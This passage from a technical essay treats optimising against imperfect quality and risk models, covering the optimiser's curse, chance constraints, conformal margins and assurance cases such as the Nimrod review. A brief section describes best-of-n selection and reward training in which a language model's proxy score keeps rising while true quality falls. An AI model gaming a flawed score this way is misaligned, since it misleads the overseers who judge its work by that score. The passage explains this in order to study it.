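Strict constraints make a crude Q harmless with respect to the harms they count correctly. In the railway example, an R that counted collisions would make "both trains turn" inadmissible. The faulty value function is correct about the other three outcomes, so the optimiser would return "both straight on". Skalse and colleagues list constrained learning among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward. Wahi argues that a hard constraint can remove an exploit more directly than a penalty, since an agent with no access to the stored answers cannot copy them.

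But a constraint protects only what it covers. Suppose the delivery firm also values rest for its drivers, z, with the same diminishing returns, and x + y + z ≤ 6. It starts with 2 of each, so U is 2.25. Q still measures only speed, and a new rule stops care from falling below 0. If rest can fall as far as −4, full optimisation leads to a speed of 10, care of 0 and rest of −4, and U is about −14. Without the rule, care could also fall to −4, and U would be about −29. The rule roughly halves the damage, but rest still falls to its lower limit.

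A constraint on harm also doesn't make the optimiser provide a benefit that Q omits. Wahi makes the related point that a format check can show that a program's output has the wrong format, but passing the check is little evidence that the content is right.

A better Q can sometimes make up for an omission in R. If the dispatcher's Q subtracted two minutes for each pedestrian injury per 100,000 trips, C's score would fall from 18 to 10, B would score 14.8, and the optimiser would return B, even though R still ignored pedestrians. With a penalty of half a minute per injury, C would score 16 and the optimiser would still return C.

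## Why choosing the best-scoring option magnifies model error

A quality function or risk model can be right on average and still be wrong about the option an optimiser picks. Its errors make some options look better than they are and others worse, so an optimiser that picks the top-scoring option will tend to pick one that looks better than it is.

### The optimizer's curse

The name comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), an article in *Management Science*. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes its simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate can expect to be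 disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment rises to 1.54 with 10 such options and 2.51 with 100.

The general result needs only a few steps. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ an unbiased estimate of it, so that E[Vᵢ] = μᵢ. Let s be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

E[V_s] ≥ E[V_j] = μ_j ≥ E[μ_s].

The first inequality holds because the highest estimate is never below the estimate for j. The second holds because no option is worth more than j. So E[V_s − μ_s] is at least zero, and it is positive whenever errors sometimes give another option a higher estimate than j's.

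The effect is small when one option is clearly better than the others. For two options whose true values differ by Δ, with the same errors as before, the expected disappointment is about 0.56 × exp(−Δ²/4), which is 0.56 when the options are equal, 0.21 when Δ = 2 and 0.01 when Δ = 4. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some simulated figures in the article but kept the conclusion that disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart.

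If the analyst knows equally little about every option and the errors are all of the same size, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice given what the analyst knows, even though its estimate is too high and the result disappoints. The overestimate may not matter much to a dispatcher who wants the fastest route, but it matters a great deal for a risk budget, because the contract compares the estimate itself with b.

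Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of how good such options usually are, and moves each estimate towards the prior's average, with noisier estimates moving further. Suppose routes of a certain type save 12 minutes on average. A new route is forecast to save 20 minutes, but the variance of the forecast's error is three times the variance of true savings between routes. The forecast then gets a weight of one quarter, and the adjusted saving is 14 minutes. A familiar route is forecast to save 17 minutes, with an error variance only a third of the variance between routes. Its forecast gets a weight of three quarters, and the adjusted saving is 15.75 minutes, which makes the familiar route the better choice.

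If the prior is right, the adjusted estimate of the winner is right on average, because each adjusted figure is an option's expected value given all the forecasts, and the choice of winner depends only on those forecasts. But the prior is also a model, and it can be wrong. If the firm took its average of 12 minutes from summer journeys and now plans for winter, the adjustment will pull every estimate towards the wrong number.

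### The curse in a constraint

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply the optimiser's curse to a budget constraint. Even if each option's cost estimate is unbiased, the options that appear to fit the budget include a disproportionate number whose costs are underestimated.

A candidate is in the dangerous set only if R has understated its risk. The optimiser returns such a candidate if its quality is higher than that of every other admissible candidate. Errors in the other direction are much less visible, because when R overstates the risk of a safe candidate and so excludes it, nobody sees what would have happened if it had been chosen.

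Suppose a list contains n dangerous candidates that all score above the safe ones. This can easily happen when speed and danger go together. Suppose also that R wrongly admits each of them with probability 5%, independently of the others. The optimiser makes a safe choice, or abstains, only if R correctly rejects all n, so the chance of a dangerous choice is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a model has a 95% chance of catching each dangerous candidate, independently of the others, it has a 40% chance of missing at least one when there are 10 and a 99.4% chance when there are 100.

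Errors often have a common cause, which changes these figures. For the middle column of the table, suppose a fault in the traffic data raises each dangerous route's chance of admission to 32% on one day in ten, and the chance is 2% on other days. The average for each route is still 5%.

| Dangerous candidates | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
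| 10 | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 67% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 88% | 5% |

If the errors are identical, R admits either all the dangerous candidates or none, and a longer list adds no risk. Errors that rarely coincide are worse than independent ones. If R never admitted two dangerous candidates at once, the chance of a dangerous choice could reach 50% with 10 candidates.

Shared errors tend to persist, so the right-hand column is less reassuring than it looks. If the 5% is an engineer's estimate of the chance that R has a permanent flaw, the optimiser will make a dangerous choice either every day or never, and the engineer does not know which.

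The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous candidates tend to score higher on quality. If quality is independent of danger, and 95 safe candidates pass the test along with about five of 100 dangerous ones, the top scorer is dangerous only about 5% of the time. So the length of the list matters most when the features that raise Q also raise the true risk.

To keep the overall chance at 5% with 100 dangerous candidates and independent errors, R can wrongly admit each one only about once in 2,000 times. Adding a margin to every estimate can achieve this. If the errors are normally distributed, the extra margin needed is about 1.6 standard deviations for 100 candidates and 2.8 for 10,000. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it removes safe candidates close to the budget, and it would have to be larger if extreme errors were more common than the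 normal distribution implies.

### Searching longer with a faulty score

The errors in the examples so far were random, but a fixed flaw in the quality function can also do more damage as the list grows. "Best-of-n" selection, a common way to use language models, draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Wahi works through a case with five possible outputs, which is small enough to calculate exactly.

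| Output | Chance per draw | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The score is nearly right for the three common outputs and badly wrong for the two rare ones. Let Fᵢ be the chance that one draw scores no higher than output i. The best of n draws scores no higher than i only if all n do, which has probability Fᵢⁿ. The chance of returning exactly i is therefore Fᵢⁿ minus the same quantity for the next output down. The formula gives these averages:

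| Draws (n) | Average score | Average true quality | Chance of returning e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |

A few draws help a lot, because they replace a with b or c. True quality peaks at eight draws. From 87 draws onwards, the result is worse on average than a single random output, but the score keeps rising, so an engineer who watched only the score would see steady progress. Testing the scorer on ordinary outputs would turn up a badly overrated output only about once in 25.

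True quality does not always rise before it falls as the number of draws grows. When Wahi puts the largest error on output a, which is already common, true quality falls from the start, and the formula gives a drop from 0.31 to 0.18 with the second draw. If the score were the true quality plus a constant, more draws would never lower true quality, because the ranking would be correct. Wahi also cites Gao and colleagues, who found that training a language model against a learned reward can keep raising the reward while an independent measure of quality declines.

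### Average accuracy is the wrong test

Engineers usually judge a model by its average error on cases held out from training. Suppose R is exact for 995 routes out of 1,000 and too low by 4 for the other five. Its average error is 0.02, which most people would call excellent. But if those five routes are the fastest, the optimiser returns one of them, and the error on that route is 4.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a realistic simulation of a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. The paper tests a published method that fits a model of employment, uses it to choose assignments, and uses a model again to estimate the benefit. The method estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of real programmes had reported gains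 of 22% to 75%.

Bastani and colleagues show that the usual remedy for the curse, choosing with one half of the data and evaluating with the other, can fail even if the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated. The remedy is meant to correct for random noise, which is the usual explanation of the curse, but it can leave bias in place. A flexible model needs regularisation to stop it from fitting noise, and this pulls its estimates towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting bias is small over the historical cases, but a new policy may move many people into regions where it is large. A second model fitted to the other half of the data can have the same bias there, in which case the evaluation repeats the first model's error.

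The real programmes may still have achieved something. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the original teams produced new estimates that do not rely on a model of outcomes. These estimates compare people who were, by chance, sent where the new policy would have sent them. They work well if the original assignment was random with known probabilities, but they can be very noisy when there are many possible assignments.

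For constraints, the best evidence comes from *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which studies optimisers that use a learned model in place of a constraint that is resource-intensive to check. Conformal prediction, a standard statistical technique, adds a margin to such a model. The engineer measures the model's errors on a random sample and chooses a margin large enough to cover, say, 90% of them.

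A safety margin that covers most decisions may not protect the one the optimiser chooses, as a simple example from the paper shows. Each decision is a pair of numbers u and v between 0 and 1, and it is safe if u + v ≤ 1. The model includes only v, so it understates the total by u. If u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.9 covers 90% of random decisions and limits the optimiser to values of v up to 0.1. Suppose the users want v as high as possible and also prefer a high u. The optimiser then always returns u = 1 and v = 0.1, for a total of 1.1. Raising the coverage to 99% lowers the total to 1.01, but the optimiser's choice is still unsafe every time.

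Thind and colleagues then tested three simulated systems: a chemical reactor that must produce enough benzene, a chemical plant that must produce enough of its product, and a water network that must maintain pressure at every junction. They ran 200 optimisation problems with each of five random seeds. The margin covered between 89% and 94% of random inputs, as intended, but it hardly changed how often the returned decision broke the true constraint.

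| System | Violations without a margin | Violations with a 90% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

A further study of the reactor and the plant looked for the cause. In the worst of 30 runs, the margin covered only 17% of the returned decisions. To test whether the model was simply poor near the edge of the permitted region, where optimisers tend to end up, the study compared the returned decisions with random inputs equally close to the edge. In almost every run, the margin covered the returned decisions less often than those inputs, by between 12 and 70 percentage points. When a penalty was added to pull the optimiser away from the edge, coverage recovered, reaching 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. Both results point to the optimiser's choice as the cause.

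### How much error a cautious rule can absorb

Kim and Jang measured what happens when a risk model underestimates the risk of every candidate. Their candidates are treatment strategies, each of which uses an uncertain amount of treatment over time. Their main test used a simulator of patients with sepsis, where they could calculate the true treatment use and survival rate of each of 21 strategies. They then distorted these figures and applied different selection rules to them.

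The naive rule picks the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those whose estimated average cost is within the budget. The chance-constrained rule considers only strategies whose estimated probability of exceeding the budget is at most 20%. A violation means the chosen strategy's true average cost is over the budget.

| Underestimate of cost | Violations, chance-constrained rule |
|---|---|
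| 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.70% |
| 40% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 33.1% |

Under the same underestimates, the naive rule violated the budget in 28.9% to 88.7% of cases. At a 30% underestimate, it violated the budget 87 times as often as the chance-constrained rule.

Much of the difference comes from caution. A strategy that seldom exceeds the budget usually has an average cost well below it, so its true average can stay within budget even when the estimate is somewhat too low. A third rule, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the estimated cost, had no violations even when costs were underestimated by 30%. But caution also worsens outcomes. In tests with random errors of 15%, the chance-constrained rule's outcomes were 16.9 percentage points below the best possible under a budget on average cost, compared with 2.5 points for the naive rule. Some of that loss would remain with perfect estimates,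 because the chance-constrained rule sets a stricter limit.

The naive rule also violated the budget more often when it had more candidates to choose from, in 8.0% of cases with 21 strategies compared with 4.6% with seven. The chance-constrained rule had no violations with either list.

In another test, the researchers estimated costs from simulated patient records using ridge regression, a simple statistical method. Its estimates were only 5.3% too low on average, but they were 28% too low for four of the strategies and 79% too high for another. The naive rule exceeded the budget in 93% to 97% of cases, and even the chance-constrained rule did so in 12% to 15%. More data did not solve the problem, because the errors came from the form of the model.

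### Correcting for selection

One kind of correction adjusts the estimated value of the chosen decision. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) approximates the optimistic bias with a formula and subtracts it, which avoids repeatedly solving the optimisation problem on different parts of the data. In an investment problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the uncorrected estimate understated the true cost, and the corrected estimate was close enough to identify the best setting. The method assumes that the constraints are known functions, so it helps more with Q than with R.

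Another approach is to bound the error for every candidate at once. If all the estimates are within a stated distance of the truth, so is the estimate for the winning candidate. Kim and Jang prove such a bound for the probability of exceeding a budget. With 349 independent people, 17 candidates and 95% confidence, the distance is about 0.10, and with 1,700 candidates it would be only about 0.13. That is useful when the tolerated probability is 20%, but not for the dispatcher, whose budget is 2 collisions in 100,000 trips.

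Thind and colleagues calibrated the margin on the optimiser's own decisions. They drew sample problems, let the optimiser solve them with a proposed margin and checked each answer with the full simulator. They wanted to certify that at most 12% of returned decisions break the constraint. A margin passed if no more than 19 of 300 fresh decisions broke the constraint, a threshold strict enough to give 95% confidence in all 40 margins together. They later tested 30 of the margins on new problems. Violation rates were at most 5% for the 22 that had passed and between 13% and 20% for the eight that had failed.

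The certificate holds only for problems from the same source and for the same optimiser, since a different solver may return different decisions. Certification also requires a way to check whether a decision is truly safe. Here a simulator did this, and choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 checks. Certifying that at most one decision in 1,000 is unsafe would take about 3,000 checked decisions with no violations. The dispatcher would struggle to check even one decision, because collisions are so rare.

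*Conformal Policy Control* warns against estimating every new policy's risk and choosing the boldest one that looks safe, because that favours policies whose risk the data understate. Its method starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how much more often a new policy may take any action. If the limit is a factor of 5, a route that made up 2% of past trips may make up at most 10% of new ones. The method then estimates the new policy's risk from the safe policy's records, reweighted to match the new frequencies. It tries stricter limits before looser ones and accepts a limit only if it and all the stricter ones pass, with an allowance for the limited amount of data.

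The guarantee covers the average loss. It assumes a safe policy with recorded losses, a known maximum loss and an unchanging environment. The proof also requires the losses to vary smoothly and the calibration to be stable, so that replacing one record would not change the result much. The method is also hard to use with a selection contract, because Clause 2 makes the optimiser return the top-scoring candidate every time, whereas the method usually needs it to choose at random between old and new behaviour. A route that the firm has never used would stay forbidden under any limit.

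Safe Bayesian optimisation allows new options, but it needs an assumption about how they relate to old ones. For example, an engineer tuning a machine starts from a setting known to be safe and fits a statistical model to the measurements. The model gives a range for the risk of every untried setting, and the algorithm tries a setting only if the top of its range is within the limit. If the ranges are correct for all settings at once, the optimiser's curse can't lead the algorithm to an unsafe one.

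The ranges are correct only if the unknown risk function is not too irregular, and the engineer has to supply a number that bounds its irregularity, such as a maximum slope. Suppose the measured risk at one setting is 1, the highest allowed risk is 2 and the engineer assumes that risk rises by at most 0.5 per unit. The algorithm may then move two units away, where the risk is 3 if it really rises by 1 per unit. Measurements can show that the assumed number is too small, but no finite set of them can show that it is large enough, because the function might rise sharply between two measured points. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues criticise the usual proofs for relying on a bound that users can rarely check. Such a bound is even harder to set for routes, because B and C may share no street and there may be no sensible way to measure the distance between them.

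### Measured and unmeasured harms

All these corrections depend on measurements of the harm, either to compare with the estimates or to fit the model, so they can deal with errors in a harm that somebody measures. Suppose the firm finds, over a very large number of trips, that its chosen routes have 2.4 collisions per 100,000 trips where R predicted 1.6. It could multiply all its estimates by 1.5. Routes B and C would then exceed the budget of 2, and the optimiser would return A.

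Calibrating R against collision records would not correct for the pedestrians on route C, because R already predicted the collisions there correctly. More collision records would only make the firm more confident in R. Selecting the best-scoring route can also make the problem worse. If one route in 20 carries a serious harm that nobody measures, and such routes are the fastest, a list of 50 routes has a 92% chance of containing at least one, and the optimiser would choose such a route on every trip until somebody noticed the harm.

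Calibration can reveal a harm that R leaves out, but only if the harm appears in the measurements. In the construction by Thind and colleagues, the model ignored u but the check added u and v, so testing the returned decisions would have exposed the problem at once. Given enough trips, counting every recorded injury on route C would likewise reveal the harm to pedestrians.

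## Assurance cases: arguing that the models are good enough

A firm with a verified optimiser, an imperfect risk model and some accident records still has to decide whether to use the optimiser. Engineers in safety-critical industries set out the reasons for such a decision in an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A proof can be part of the evidence, but how much confidence it adds depends mostly on how likely the models are to be wrong.

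### How much a proof can add

A calculated risk is the risk if the argument behind the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the overall risk also includes the case in which the argument fails. Applied to a risk model, their formula is

P(harm) = P(harm if the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose engineers prove that, according to their model, the chance of a disaster is at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹). They think there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound and that, if it is, the chance of a disaster would be one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the proved bound.

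| Proved bound | Chance that the model is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1% | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.5% | 0.5001 × 10⁻⁵ |

Making the proved bound a thousand times tighter lowers the overall risk by about 0.01%. Halving the doubt about the model halves it.

Ord and colleagues split soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model built from it is adequate, and the calculations are correct. A machine-checked proof helps mainly with the calculations. If the three parts hold with probabilities of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the total doubt is about 1.2%, and eliminating calculation errors reduces it only to 1.1%. Proof matters more where calculations are error-prone, as they often are. Ord and colleagues cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* which found about 11% of statistical results flawed,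 largely through rounding and transcription errors. They also cite a bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries that went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very large lists.

The formula matters less to the dispatcher, whose budget is much looser than one in a billion. Suppose R either is right about route C, with a risk of 1.6 per 100,000 trips, or has missed the pedestrians, which makes the true risk 5.6. If p is the chance that R has missed them, the expected risk is 1.6 + 4p, which reaches the budget of 2 only when p is 10%. But the firm wanted every chosen route to be within the budget, and when p is 10% there is a 10% chance that C exceeds it on every trip. The optimizer's curse can also make R more likely to be wrong about the route the optimiser picks than about a typical route, and p has to reflect the doubt about the chosen route.

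One objection is that doubt about a model could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary probabilities. But when the estimate is one in a billion, there is hardly any room below it, so almost any other value will be higher.

The numbers are also hard to justify. Nobody has a record of how often disasters follow from unsound models of a new system, and Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are very unlikely to be available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the Challenger launch, replies that risk managers often still have to work with rough expert judgements, because they must choose between options, one of which is doing nothing.

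That reply justifies making an estimate, but the estimate is still imprecise. If the chance of disaster under an unsound model is anywhere from one in a million to one in ten, the overall risk in the example could be anywhere from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³, so a regulator should not treat 10⁻⁵ as a measurement. But across that whole range, doubt about the model contributes more to the risk than the proved bound does, so the advice to work on the model rather than the proof still holds.

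### Possibly perfect systems

Ord and colleagues note that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt, because both would have to fail. Engineers do something similar when they build two safety systems. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary one, either of which can shut down the reactor.

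If two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, it is unsafe to assume that they will fail together only once in a million, as experiments with separately written programs have shown. Some demands are difficult for every design, so a demand that makes the first program fail is more likely than usual to make the second fail too.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, identified a case in which multiplication is legitimate. They call a safety system, or channel, "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it is used. Let p_A be the chance that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand and p_B the chance that channel B is not perfect. The whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. For someone who already knows p_A, learning that B is imperfect gives no further information about whether A will fail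 on a random demand. The chance that the system fails is therefore at most

p_A × p_B.

If p_A is one in 1,000 and p_B is 1%, the bound is one in 100,000. This is conservative because it rests on the assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

Littlewood and Rushby use the term "perfection" rather than "correctness" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, which are often wrong. To argue that p_B is small, an assessor therefore needs both a proof and good reason to believe that the formal specification captures the critical properties. The dispatcher's optimiser is correct but imperfect by this standard, because it satisfies its contract yet sends the van down route C.

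A program either has a fault or does not, so it may seem odd to say that one has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining the program as a random pick from all those that the same kind of team might have produced, working on the same problem with the same methods. That gives the probability a meaning, but nobody has a large sample of such programs from which to estimate it.

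Assessors are also uncertain about p_A and p_B, and one mistake can affect both. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that the engineers misunderstood which conditions are dangerous, so neither channel responds when it should. The bound rises from one in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000, and nearly all of that comes from the shared misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby show that, on plausible assumptions, assessors can allow for such dependence by estimating only three numbers. A follow-up, *Conservative bounds for the pfd*, derives a cautious estimate that assessors can update after a run of demands without a failure, and discusses difficulties with this reasoning. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the work to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

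A second program that checked each of the dispatcher's routes against the same R would miss the same risks. A check that used separate injury records might catch them.

### Goal Structuring Notation

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can be ordinary prose, but it is then easy to lose track of which evidence supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, presents the argument as a diagram with a few kinds of element.

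- A goal is a claim, such as "the van's route is within the risk budget".
- A strategy explains how the goals beneath it support the goal above.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test report or a proof.
- A context states the conditions in which a claim applies, or defines its terms.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice, such as the choice of a strategy.

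*Safety Case Patterns*, an early introduction to the notation, includes an example strategy labelled "Argument by elimination of all hazards". A context in the same figure reads "All Identified System Hazards". The word "identified" matters because engineers can show that they have dealt with every hazard on a list, but to conclude that the system is safe, they must also claim that the list is good enough.

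### A case for the route dispatcher

The top claim in the dispatcher's case is that the routes the optimiser returns carry a true risk of at most 2 per 100,000 trips. As context, the firm states the area, the van type, the one-year period, and that "risk" includes every collision and every injury to anyone. The strategy is to argue separately about the proof, the two models, the environment and day-to-day operation.

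| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The program in use satisfies the three clauses of the contract. | A machine-checked proof, a list of its assumptions and tests of the code around it | The firm has changed the program since the proof. |
| Adequacy of R | No admissible route has a true risk above its estimate. | A hazard analysis and a comparison of predicted with recorded collisions | R does not count injuries to pedestrians. |
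| Adequacy of Q | A high score means a good delivery and does not favour dangerous routes. | Actual journey times, parcel damage and a review of the top-scoring routes | The fastest routes pass schools. |
| Environment | Roads, traffic and vans are as the models assume. | Map-update logs, traffic counts and brake inspections | A closed bridge stays on the map for a day. |
| Operation | Drivers follow the returned route, and staff respond properly when there is none. | Location records, incident reports and practice runs | When the optimiser abstains, a hurried dispatcher chooses route D. |

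An assurance case that covers only safety might omit most of the branch on Q. The firm should still keep the claim that Q does not favour dangerous routes, since a high Q score can lead the optimiser to a harm that R leaves out.

The last column contains defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as hospital records showing four pedestrian injuries per 100,000 trips on route C. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. If drivers seldom report minor injuries, a clean incident log is weak evidence that R is adequate, even if R is right.

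The original R leaves out pedestrians, so the second branch fails and the firm cannot make this case with it. The firm could revise R to count every recorded injury. The optimiser would then return route B, whose estimate of 1.9 is only 0.1 under the budget. Even if the records matched that estimate exactly, the firm would need more than 50 million trips on B to be 95% confident that the route's true risk was within the budget. For route A, with an estimate of 1.5, about 2 million trips would be enough. The firm might reasonably choose A and accept three more minutes of driving because the case for it is easier to make.

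Doubts also accumulate across a case. If the firm is 95% confident in each of the five branches, its confidence that all five hold could be as low as 75%, and is about 77% if the branches are independent.

### Patterns for proofs and for confidence

People who write safety cases reuse argument patterns, which are templates with gaps for the details of a system. *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, by Hawkins and Kelly, collects patterns for the claims they would expect in any software safety case. In 2009 Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly published a pattern for evidence from formal analysis. It places the analysis result within a wider argument, in which engineers also have to justify the formal model and the translation of safety requirements into formal properties.

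*Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification* describes software that fills in an argument pattern from a verification tool's output. Denney and Pai want to show reviewers the reasoning behind the evidence, so that reviewers can judge whether the evidence suits its purpose. The tool can supply what it proved, but a person still has to supply the evidence about pedestrians or brakes.

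Large assurance cases often mix claims about the system with remarks about how good the evidence is. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed separating the two and called the result an assured safety argument. The safety argument covers hazards and how engineers control them. A separate confidence argument covers the links in the safety argument, such as why a test result supports a claim or why a stated context is appropriate. For each link, the engineers list what they still do not know and justify accepting those gaps.

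In the dispatcher's case, the claim that recorded collisions match R's predictions belongs in the safety argument. The confidence argument would cover how many trips the records include, who filled them in, and whether they come from the routes the optimiser picks. The choice of routes matters because a model can be accurate on ordinary routes but badly wrong about the ones the optimiser selects.

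Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, went further and asked for mostly deductive arguments. In a deductive step, the lower claims must guarantee the upper one. A looser case for the dispatcher might place the proof and some collision statistics beneath the top claim and let the reader judge whether they are enough. The deductive version must state the premise that H(c) ≤ R(c), so a reviewer can challenge it. The uncertainty remains, because the step from collision statistics to that premise is still inductive.

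*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that Assurance 2.0 combines three perspectives. The positive perspective covers building the argument and weighing the evidence with subjective probabilities. The negative perspective covers searching for defeaters and trying to resolve them. The residual perspective covers the defeaters that remain, which somebody has to accept before the case is complete.

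An older way to express confidence is to count defeaters. If engineers have listed ten reasons for doubt and resolved nine, they report a "Baconian probability" of 9|10. The fraction shows neither how much confidence has grown nor how serious each doubt is. The unresolved doubt could be the missing pedestrians, and a team that never thought of them could report 9|9. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single number can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). That paper uses a logical reasoning program to analyse the content of assurance cases. This can help a reviewer with a large argument, but a consistent case can still omit a harm.

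### Evidence that the list of harms is good enough

Engineers cannot prove that they have thought of every harm, but they can show that they searched in a way likely to find most of them. Several hazard analysis methods exist for this.

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each part of a design. Chemical engineers developed the method for flows in pipes, but it also works for information. For "the optimiser sends a route to the driver", the team might use "late" to consider a van that leaves with yesterday's route, and "no" to ask what happens when the optimiser abstains. The method is good at finding deviations from the intended design, but it may miss harms that occur when the system works as intended, as on route C.

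System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, begins with the losses that people want to prevent. The analysts map who or what controls each process and what feedback the controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it could cause a loss if it is missing, given in the wrong circumstances, given too early or too late, stopped too soon or continued too long. The instruction "Take route C", for example, is dangerous when children are leaving school, even if no component has failed. The analysts would also notice that the optimiser receives no information about pedestrians. But if they define the loss as "a collision between vehicles" instead of "an injury to anyone", this analysis can leave out pedestrians too.

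ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by a function's limitations or foreseeable misuse rather than by faults. For example, a camera with no fault might still fail to recognise a person carrying a large mirror. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the design, and search for unknown ones through road tests, simulation and other methods. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is weaker and more realistic than claiming that no unknown hazards remain.

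Incident reports give some indication of how much a list is missing. Suppose the firm sorts 200 reports by type of harm and finds four types that appear only once. A rule that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing estimates a 4 in 200, or 2%, chance that the next incident will be of a new type. If the firm has 150 incidents a year, it should expect about three to be of types it has not yet seen.

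The rule assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones and that people report every type equally well. It estimates how often new types will occur but not how severe they will be, so any one of the three could be a scratched bumper or a death.

Two teams can also look for hazards separately, and the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards and the other 18, with 15 on both lists. The first team found 15 of the second team's 18, or 83%. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 24 in total. The teams have found 23 between them, so roughly one is missing. But teams with the same training tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low. People with different experience of the road, such as a cyclist, a pedestrian and a driver, may therefore be a better check than three engineers.

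Each of these methods supports the claim that the list is good enough for its purpose, but none removes the uncertainty about whether the list is complete. A careful assurance case therefore records how its authors searched, when they stopped, and what new incident would make them revisit the list.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft that had been in service for decades, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and the company QinetiQ had been engaged to review it.

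Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. He thought a careful one could have prevented the accident. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The people involved had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

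The same mistake could happen with a selection contract. A firm that had already bought the optimiser might commission an assurance case for it, fill the first branch with an impressive proof, and leave "adequacy of R" open with a promise to return to it.

In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, Leveson argued that confirmation bias contributes to the problem even when the work is careful. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to explain away the rest. Asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages this bias, so she wanted them to spend their effort trying to show that it is unsafe.

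Defenders of safety cases have several answers. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter and more practical, and suggested calling them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby's method incorporates Leveson's advice by having people search for defeaters and write counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. Defenders can also answer that engineers who follow a checklist can be biased too, and that a written argument at least lets an outsider see where the bias has entered.

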